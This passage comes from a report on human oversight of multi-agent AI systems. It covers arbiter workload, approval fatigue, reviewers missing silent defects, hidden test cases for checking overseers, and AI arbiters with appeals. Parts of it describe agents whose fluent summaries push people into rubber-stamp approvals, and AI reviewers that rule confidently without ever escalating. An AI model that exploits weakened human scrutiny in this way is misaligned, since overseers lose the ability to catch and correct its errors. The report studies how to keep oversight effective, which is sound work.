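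The same thing would happen at the retailer. Suppose rulings still average six minutes, but 27 out of every 29 take two minutes and the other two take an hour. With 24 agents and first come, first served, the mean time to a ruling rises from 19 minutes to 53, because short cases wait behind long ones. If the manager takes the short cases first, the mean falls to 27 minutes, but the hour-long cases then wait 59 minutes before she starts on them, up from 47. The dispute over the Christmas order, where $10,000 is at stake, is one of the long ones. She should therefore give most weight to the loss that each minute of delay adds. With 29 agents and six-minute rulings, changing the order can't help, because she would still have 61 minutes of work in every hour.

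Sycara and Lewis describe two experiments with people who supervised simulated rescue robots. In the first, people performed better when they could see the robots' requests for help. But those who saw only the oldest request did worse than those who saw the whole queue, even though all the repairs took equally long. In the second, the repairs varied in length. People whose display put the shortest repair first did about as well as those who saw the whole queue, and both groups made fewer false identifications of victims than people who had to take requests in order. People who saw the whole queue missed more victims than either other group. So software can usefully direct a person's attention, though these results don't show that one display is best for everything.

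Mau (2007) goes further in her thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, and argues that the original fan-out formula gives a lower bound for any practical team. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who found the same formula too generous. The difference comes largely from how each pair got their results. In Mau and Dolan's simulations, the robots always knew how long their problems would take and reported them at once, and the simulated person worked through the list without missing anything. Cummings and Mitchell studied real people, and most of the time they lost came from failing to notice problems.

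Disputes between agents probably fit the second description better. Software can report a dispute promptly, but it may not be able to predict how long the ruling will take. For example, the dispute over 400 units looked like a two-minute stock query until someone noticed that nobody had defined "available".

### Commanding 100 robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a very large group comes from a field exercise run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the "swarm commander" who deployed the robots at an Army training site built to resemble a town. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says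 that more than 100 ground and aerial robots took part in the final exercise and that each overload lasted three to five minutes.

She attributes the result largely to how little the commander had to do for each robot. The team prepared a mission plan in advance, and the commander started it by pressing a button. If more was needed, the commander chose from ready-made "plays", like a quarterback, adjusted one and sent it to many robots at once. The robots handled routine problems themselves. For example, when a drone's battery ran low, it requested a replacement and flew back.

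This is close to Sycara and Lewis's constant effort, and it isn't arbitration. A commander who sends a play tells the robots what to do next. She doesn't have to find out why two of them hold different beliefs or decide which of two people's goals comes first, because the designers have settled such matters beforehand. The battery rule, for instance, determines which drone flies and which one returns, so the commander has no dispute to resolve. If 100 of the retailer's agents all dealt with one another and disagreed at the assumed rate, they would produce about 124 cases an hour, which would take one person more than 12 hours to handle.

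The nearest equivalent to a play is a standing ruling, such as the definition of "available". Both cover any number of agents, but only in situations that the person who wrote them foresaw. Sycara and Lewis observe that when designers build in a swarm's behaviour, people have difficulty redirecting the swarm while it is running. A new kind of dispute therefore has to go to someone who can read both sides.

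Describing these exercises as the work of "one person" is also debatable. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another team in the same DARPA programme, divides the human work among five roles. The swarm commander kept track of the situation but didn't command the swarm directly. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the individual robots. If the stock manager has an IT team that restarts failed agents and an assistant who prepares the case files, the company should count their time too.

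A limit found in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note that naming a universal limit is impractical because the manageable number depends so much on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. They had 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and report the colour of one that disappeared. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones rose or fell by two from one clip to the next, but it dropped when the number rose by eight or more. The study tested only watching, and Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most of that in practice, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

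### People who run several language-model agents

Researchers have studied how programmers supervise language-model agents more closely than they have studied any other group. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. They let agents work on only a few tasks at a time because they cared about the software's quality and wanted to keep control of it.

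For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people from one research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Three was the most common number of agents, and each person's usual maximum was between three and eight. One interviewee said that with five or six agents they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another spread small, isolated issues across 20 cloud sessions. The interviewees generally separated their agents' work to prevent interference, which is similar to giving each agent fewer partners.

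Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that showed which agent needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of programming work) 63% faster and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Better displays helped them keep track of more agents but apparently didn't make it easier to judge what an agent had done. That judgement takes up most of an arbiter's six minutes, so a similar dashboard might shorten the stock manager's waits but not the time she needs for each ruling.

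A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), had similar results. Of its 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of reviewing code they hadn't written. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

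No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many disputes between language-model agents one person can settle. Existing studies measure finished tasks, perceived effort and the number of agents running, and their participants mostly tried to prevent conflicts between agents. A realistic test would give people growing numbers of agents with conflicting records and goals, and measure whether they ruled correctly and in time.

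Until someone runs one, the retailer will have to measure its own queue. For each case, it should record which agents disagreed, when the dispute began, and when the manager started and finished. It should also add agents one or two at a time. Going from three agents to four doubles the number of pairs from three to six. If the number of cases also doubles, the effort is growing in proportion to the number of pairs. If cases rise by only a third, it is growing in proportion to the number of agents. If each pair has one dispute every 40 hours, the retailer would have to distinguish six cases a week from four, which would probably take a month or two.

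## How human judgement holds up under load

A queue shows whether rulings arrive on time but not whether they are right. With 29 agents, the retailer's stock manager received 61 minutes of work an hour and fell steadily behind. If she stopped opening the agents' records and cut each ruling from six minutes to four, the mean time to a ruling would settle at about 12 minutes, and she would appear to have caught up. People complain about late rulings straight away, but they may not notice a careless one until a customer's order fails to arrive.

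*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review their output. Scrutiny can weaken long before an error gets through, so a company can't rely on failures to detect that its arbiter is overloaded.

### Bias, fatigue, lost awareness and lost skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias overlook problems the system didn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. The stock manager might never ask about inspection because neither agent mentioned it, or she might accept a recommended verdict that the count at the dock contradicts. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions,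 so an error rate from one setting may not apply in another.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as what happens when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A manager who has confirmed the lower stock figure 40 times in a row may confirm it again before reading the case.

A human arbiter can also lose situation awareness, which is her perception and understanding of what is going on around her. Someone who runs a warehouse knows that a lorry is late and that the inspector is off sick. If agents run the warehouse and the arbiter sees only their disputes, she may have to rule without knowing either fact.

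Skill loss takes longer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the parts nobody could automate and takes away the daily practice that would prepare her for them. She therefore needs more training than before. The stock manager's hardest cases, such as deciding what "available" should mean for a new kind of product, depend on knowledge she gained by doing work the agents now do.

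Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to present-day agents. They argue that current designs make people worse at oversight, because the agent asks for one approval after another, describes its work fluently, and gives the person little to do in between. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired person approves quickly, the developer's training process counts that approval as a success, and the next version writes smoother summaries that are even easier to approve.

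Their position goes further than their evidence. They report no experiment of their own but review studies of older automation, studies of people who relied on wrong advice from AI, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. They call some of the evidence on lost skill "emerging" or "initial". One study they cite measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite unlike ruling on a dispute. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, but recent experiments do support the narrower claim that people miss agents' errors while believing they have checked for them.

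### Errors that pass the obvious checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that passed the check, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

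One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero. The table covers the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Started with a silent defect | 71 |
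| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, which left 43 of the 71 unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking, but often not of the thing that was wrong. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

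Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The results suggest that a company's programmers would resolve fewer silent defects if using agents eroded their skill, but don't show that it does.

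Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give each side some support. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of that. However, their confidence didn't become a better guide to their accuracy. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

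The study didn't vary the workload. People made these errors with only one agent and one task at a time, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

### What agent developers report

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it takes certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier Anthropic figure, relayed by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Many people stop reviewing individual steps and let the agent run without asking. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and people who have completed about 750 sessions do it in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber.

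An approval rate can't show how carefully people read requests. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. Someone who judges every request correctly approves 99% of them, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A third person could refuse 30 harmless requests and approve everything else, including all 10 dangerous ones, for a lower rate of 97%.

A test with known answers is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that in an Anthropic test, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences in the commands or people between short and long sessions. Anthropic published the comparison to promote the classifier, so an independent replication would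 be useful.

The test also differs from arbitration because a permission request has an obvious easy answer, while a dispute requires the person to choose between two claims. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. They may be reading plans more closely, or they may want something different from what the agent proposed. Either way, a case file with a recommended verdict and a "Confirm" button would make a ruling much more like a permission request.

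It's less clear how much time people spend supervising agents. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to usage data from Anthropic, but that figure doesn't separate time spent checking, redirecting or settling conflicts from other use.

### When programmers doubled their output

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the main version. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

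The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

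The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went to quick approvals and software. By a rough calculation, 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review.

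He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that reviewers were still catching as many errors. The merge rate depends partly on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become more lenient. The reversal rate leaves out unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Stable rates could also mean that the automated reviewers were good, or that human review had never caught many serious errors. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the code carefully. To separate these explanations, the company would have to plant known defects and count how many its reviewers found.

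Other studies of code review have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, though pull requests from all five merged faster. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests also attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may pay normal attention to the AI-written changes they read but have too many to read them all.

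Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so some of the apparent effect of AI may come from a few very productive people whose work gets little review.

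### A power cut and hundreds of robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests surged within hours. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff, who don't drive the cars, send advice about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

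According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

More details came out at a city hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants and that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. Some cars stopped more than once, and some may have been stuck in traffic rather than waiting for an answer. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve and an ambulance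 delayed by 40 minutes. Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services also surged, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

The autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If all 70 assistants had been on duty, each would have covered about 36 cars in Waymo's fleet of more than 2,500. Waymo declined to disclose the actual ratio. But even a ratio that works well on a normal day gives little protection when all the cars need help for the same reason.

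Suppose 800 cars each ask for help in 1% of minutes, or eight requests a minute on average. If they ask independently, fewer than one minute in 10,000 will have more than 20 requests. If a shared cause makes them all ask in the same minute, there will be no requests in 99 minutes out of 100 and 800 requests in the other. The average is still eight, so a company that plans its staffing around the average would staff both situations the same way.

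When many disagreements share a cause, waiting can also do more harm. One robotaxi that stops at a junction for three minutes is a nuisance, but hundreds stopping at once can block a fire engine and each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. The retailer can safely hold one disputed order while the manager decides, but holding every order could empty the shelves.

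The outage didn't involve arbitration, since each request was about one car's next move and no two cars had conflicting claims. Waymo's account also gives no error rate for the assistants' answers, so it is evidence of delay but not of bad judgement. But a surge also puts pressure on judgement, because the person deciding has to choose between late rulings and hasty ones. At the retailer with 24 agents, the manager gets 6.9 cases an hour and can decide ten. If a faulty delivery file added 30 cases at once, and this happened once every ten working days, her average load would rise only from 69% to 73% of her time. But she has capacity for just 3.1 extra cases an hour, so at her normal pace the backlog would take almost ten hours to clear. To clear it within an hour, she would have to decide each case in under 100 seconds instead of six minutes.

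She can avoid that choice if she notices that the cases share a cause and issues one ruling for all of them. Waymo later did something similar by giving its cars information about regional outages so they would need less confirmation. It also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for urgent problems. Another option is to reduce the number of machines before the surge. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A few days later, it agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

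### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and intervene in the system's operation.

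A 2026 amendment postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A dispute over warehouse stock would probably fall outside both groups. But if the retailer's agents disagreed about which job applicants to reject, the person settling the dispute would probably need the powers that Article 14 describes.

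Those powers don't guarantee good decisions. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could inspect, test and change the code, and knew the automatic check was incomplete, but still left most of the silent defects in place. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet such demands at every decision. A company can test whether its own overseers can meet them.

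### Testing the arbiter with hidden cases

A hidden test case looks like an ordinary dispute, but the retailer already knows the answer. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors of this kind "canaries". The retailer could take an old dispute that a careful count later settled, change the product and the date, and put it in the manager's queue. Software would record her ruling without sending it to the agents. If the case is about a definition, the known answer must come from a rule that someone with authority has already written down.

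Across the cases, the right answer should favour each agent equally often and sometimes contradict the default or recommended verdict. Some cases should arrive in quiet hours and others during surges or late in a shift. In a few, the agents should agree on a plausible claim that the independent evidence contradicts.

If she gets 45 of 50 right, she scores 90%, but the 95% interval for her true accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. With a true accuracy of 78%, she would get 45 or more right only about one time in 40, and with 97%, she would get 45 or fewer right about as rarely. Her score is strong evidence that she isn't just guessing, but she could still be getting a fifth of her cases wrong.

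Comparing quiet hours with busy ones takes more cases. If she got 45 of 50 right when it was quiet and 40 of 50 when it was busy, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, the retailer would need about 200 hidden cases in each condition. At three a day, that would take more than six months. Detecting a fall from 90% to 60% would take only about 32 in each, so the retailer could detect a serious decline within weeks but not a slight one.

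In the meantime, the company can watch how she decides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. At the retailer, it would be worrying if the manager decided a dispute over a definition as quickly as a stock query, or no longer opened the delivery notes. These signs aren't proof, because she may be faster only because she has learned the job. If so, her accuracy on hidden cases should not drop.

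A habit of favouring one agent is another warning sign. If each agent is right in half of 50 hidden cases but she sides with the purchasing agent in 36, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about three times in 1,000. In live cases, the same pattern might be justified, because the purchasing agent may have better records. The retailer can also show her the same evidence twice, some weeks apart, with the agents' names and the order of their claims swapped. If her ruling follows the name or the position, she isn't basing it on the evidence.

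If the stock manager misses several hidden cases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures such as a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The stock manager could, for example, spend a morning a month inspecting deliveries herself.

The company should tell her that it uses hidden cases, though not which ones they are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to suit the measure. If the retailer sets a minimum decision time, for example, she can meet it by leaving a file open while she does something else. Her accuracy on hidden cases is harder to manipulate, as long as she can't tell them from real ones.

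## What to do when one person is not enough

If the retailer grows to 40 agents that all deal with one another, they form 780 pairs. If each pair has one dispute every 40 hours, the agents produce 19.5 cases an hour, almost twice the ten that the stock manager can decide. To limit her to seven an hour, which would fill 70% of her time, the company has to keep 64% of the cases from reaching her. It has six ways to do this.

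| Remedy | Load it removes | What it requires | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | Disputes about missing or outdated facts | Agents that read it before acting, and someone who keeps it correct | Mostly theory | Every agent acts on the same wrong entry |
| Fewer links | Disputes between agents that no longer share work | Tasks that divide cleanly | Arithmetic and vendor advice | Separated agents still compete for something |
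| General rules | Repeats of disputes a person has already decided | Causes that recur | Design guides without tests | A rule covers a case its author didn't foresee |
| More human arbiters | None, but each person gets a smaller share | A way to keep rulings consistent | A small robot study | Two people give contradictory rulings |
| AI arbiter with appeal | Routine disputes | Test cases with known answers | Tests among AI systems | Nobody appeals a wrong ruling |
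| Automatic stop | None, but cases can wait longer | A measurable limit and a safe state to hold | A stock market crash | A linked system keeps running |

### Preventing disputes

To estimate how much a shared record would reduce the load, the retailer can take 100 past disputes and count how many ended as soon as someone produced the current record. If 30 did, the load would fall from 19.5 cases an hour to about 13.7, which is still too many. The reduction could easily be smaller, since agents that ignored or withheld information accounted for less than 3% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues analysed.

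Agents can also read the same facts and draw opposite conclusions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes agents that linked one sign in a patient's skull to opposite rotations of the same bone. Recording the sign more carefully would not have settled their disagreement. And if someone at the retailer types 4,000 instead of 400 into the record, all the agents will sell stock that doesn't exist, and the manager's queue will get shorter because none of them disagree.

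Reducing the number of links between agents has a larger effect on the number of cases. Four groups of ten agents contain 180 pairs, which produce 4.5 cases an hour. Having one agent from each group also deal with its counterparts in the other three adds only six pairs.

The retailer should group its agents by product rather than by function, because the agent that buys lamps and the agent that sells them depend on the same stock figure. AWS recommends tracking which pairs of agents and which resources cause the most conflicts, and redesigning how those agents coordinate.

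Poudel and colleagues point out that many classical schemes assume a coordinator who knows the state of the whole system and every agent's objectives. That assumption fails when different people design the agents, when each agent knows only part of the situation, or when privacy rules keep data apart. The retailer might be able to use a single coordinating agent for its own agents, but not for a supplier's.

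### Turning rulings into rules

Some disputes will still recur, and the company can settle those with rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends specifying which agent's role takes precedence for each type of task, and warns that failing to do so leads to contradictory outputs or endless loops.

AWS suggests three kinds of policy: a priority order for contested resources, confidence scores for conflicting decisions, and instructions for undoing actions that break a constraint. Confidence scores look like the weakest of these, because models tend to be overconfident. AWS also advises storing the policies separately from the arbiter, so a company can correct a bad one without rebuilding anything.

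The manager's past rulings are a good source of rules, because software can test a draft rule against them. If a draft gives the same answer as the manager in 19 of 20 old cases, someone should read the remaining case, since either the manager made a mistake or the rule needs an exception.

A rule can still give wrong results in a new situation. Defining "available" as "passed inspection" works for lamps, but when the retailer starts selling gift cards, which nobody inspects, the stock page will show none. The agents will agree on that figure, so no dispute will alert the manager. The company therefore needs to review its rules whenever it starts selling a new kind of product, even if there are no disputes in the queue.

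### Adding human arbiters

Two arbiters can decide 20 cases an hour, which is barely enough for the full 19.5, and by standard queueing theory the mean time to a ruling would be about two hours. With three arbiters taking cases from one queue, it would fall to about eight minutes.

With one queue, anyone may rule on anything, so two arbiters could define "available" differently on the same morning. The retailer could instead give each person a subject, such as stock, orders or customer promises, so that one person answers each kind of question. If the cases divided evenly, each person would receive 6.5 an hour, and the mean time would be about 17 minutes. That is twice as long as with one queue, because one arbiter can be idle while another has a backlog.

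Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, studied what a second person adds when people supervise robots. They had 48 novices search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Half of the individuals and pairs had six bomb-finding robots. The other half also had eight outdoor mine-clearing robots, which needed less attention.

| Result after 20 minutes | One person | Two people together |
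|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bomb robots only | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Bomb robots in use, on average | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, both kinds of robot | 28.0 | 30.5 |

The second person added little, and Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task. Because there were only five buildings, extra bomb robots hardly helped, and the remaining mines became harder to find as people cleared the obvious ones. But new cases keep reaching an overloaded arbiter whether or not she has decided the old ones, so a second arbiter should help the retailer more than a second operator helped with this task.

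The workload results are more encouraging. When people had both kinds of robot, those in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure than those who worked alone. Three-quarters of those who worked alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success satisfactory or better.

Nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one person concentrated on mines. The more unevenly a pair divided the mine-clearing robots, the more mines it found, with a correlation of 0.89. There was no such relationship for bombs. This somewhat supports dividing cases by subject, though with so few pairs, the more capable pairs may have been more likely to specialise.

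Both people could also give orders to the same robot. If the orders conflicted, the robot followed the most recent one. At the retailer, the same rule would let the last arbiter to rule override the others, so the company should name one person to settle disagreements between arbiters.

Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether operators should run as many robots as they can. In the model, a robot's performance declines while its operator attends to others, and an operator with spare time can help it early. Performance peaked when operators kept about half of their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after the model deducted 20% for communication. The 50% figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to cut the number of arbiters so far that each is fully busy.

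### When nobody can judge the whole case

Adding people doesn't help if no single person knows enough to decide. Suppose an AI arbiter attributes each stock discrepancy to the warehouse, a supplier's contract, the accounts or the website. The warehouse supervisor can tell whether the warehouse is at fault, but if it isn't, she can't say which of the other three is.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a way to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. For each question, the company picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives the full answer, while a no rules out one option.

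Suppose the retailer collects 300 cases in which the specialist said no, and in 20 of them the AI had chosen exactly the cause that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong causes, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. A wrong answer therefore has a one-in-three chance of being caught. Twenty caught errors imply about 60 in total, so the AI is right about 80% of the time. In general, with K options,

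estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Here q is 280/300, which gives 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.8.

A partial answer contains less information than a full one, so the company needs more of them. To match the precision of one full answer, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A partial answers, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.5 in this example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20% of the time.

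In tests on summaries of medical research sorted by type of disease, a model's accuracy was estimated at 70.4% from full answers and 68.8% from partial answers. On a set of 496 Japanese company reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% from full answers and 10.8% from partial ones. Combining both kinds of answer gave the steadiest estimates. Yin and colleagues also used partial answers to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the designs it found beat the hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

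No specialists took part, however, and the partial answers were generated from questions whose correct answers were already known. The paper acknowledges that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which many disputes don't have. One promising use is debugging, where each engineer can often say that a fault doesn't come from their part of the product.

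Partitioned supervision is better for auditing an AI arbiter than for deciding individual disputes. If exactly one of four equally likely causes is right, finding it by asking one specialist at a time takes 2.25 specialists on average. At six minutes each, that is 13.5 minutes of human time per case. The method can therefore make a case decidable while adding to the total human workload.

### Passing only the hard cases upward

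Most disputes don't need rare expertise, so another way to organise arbiters is by the difficulty of the disputes they handle. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models how firms divide up knowledge. If it were easy to tell who could solve each problem, a firm could send it straight to that person. When this is hard to tell, the best arrangement in the model is a hierarchy, in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn the rarer and harder ones.

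This saves training as well as specialists' time. If an assistant at the retailer could learn within a few weeks to settle four in five disputes, the company wouldn't need every arbiter to have the stock manager's experience. The stock manager would receive only 3.9 of the 19.5 cases an hour. However, two people have to read every case that moves up.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later work on such organisations in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* and describe the early empirical evidence as supportive, but that evidence concerns firms made up of people. The arrangement depends on workers realising when they can't solve a problem. A new assistant who has never seen a supplier's contract will probably ask for help, but an AI system at the same level may produce a confident ruling, as the reviewer models did in Ali's tests, where they never escalated.

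### Errors and appeals with an AI arbiter

Suppose the retailer nevertheless puts an AI arbiter at the lower level, and it settles 80% of the disputes, or 15.6 an hour, leaving 3.9 for the manager. If 10% of its rulings are wrong, it makes about 1.6 errors an hour, or more than 12 in an eight-hour day. The wrong rulings take effect unless someone appeals or checks them.

The value of appeals depends on who makes them. The table assumes that the manager corrects every wrong ruling that reaches her.

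| What losing agents do | Appeals per hour | Manager's total cases per hour | Errors that stand per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never appeal | 0 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Appeal 80% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones | 2.7 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Always appeal | 15.6 | 19.5 | She can't keep up |

The workload in the middle row seems manageable at six minutes a case, but the disputes that reach the manager may take longer because an AI arbiter should settle the easy ones. At 12 minutes each, 6.6 cases an hour would take 79 minutes. Even the 3.9 cases that the arbiter passes on directly would fill 78% of her time. The retailer should therefore measure how long the remaining cases take before assuming she has time for appeals.

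Agents may also fail to appeal when they should. Because models often share errors, the losing agent may accept a wrong ruling. The company can let other people appeal, such as a warehouse worker who sees that the ruling is wrong. It can also have the manager check a random one in 20 of the AI's rulings, which would add about 0.8 cases an hour. These checks would catch few individual errors but reveal within a few weeks if the arbiter had become much worse.

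AWS advises against sending every interaction through the arbiter, because this would create a bottleneck. In its design, the arbiter acts only when an agent explicitly calls it, and disputes it can't resolve go to a person automatically. The retailer would still need its own check for conflicts that the agents haven't detected.

Some matters shouldn't reach the AI arbiter. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a design for automated homes, resolves conflicting commands to one device in stages. A command from the safety agent always wins. A language model decides the other conflicts given the full context, and the system logs every ruling with its reasons. Product recalls at the retailer already take precedence in this way. The company could also confine the AI arbiter to violations that a program can check, as the evidence gate did.

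### Tests of AI overseers

Tiered Agentic Oversight, the medical system of Kim and colleagues, comes close to Garicano's hierarchy. One agent chooses the medical roles a case needs, such as nurse, physician or cardiologist, and another assigns agents in those roles to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning, and whether the case should move up. A case moves up if any agent in the tier recommends it or the tier as a whole does. The higher tier can refuse the case and return it with feedback. At the end, a separate agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the final assessment.

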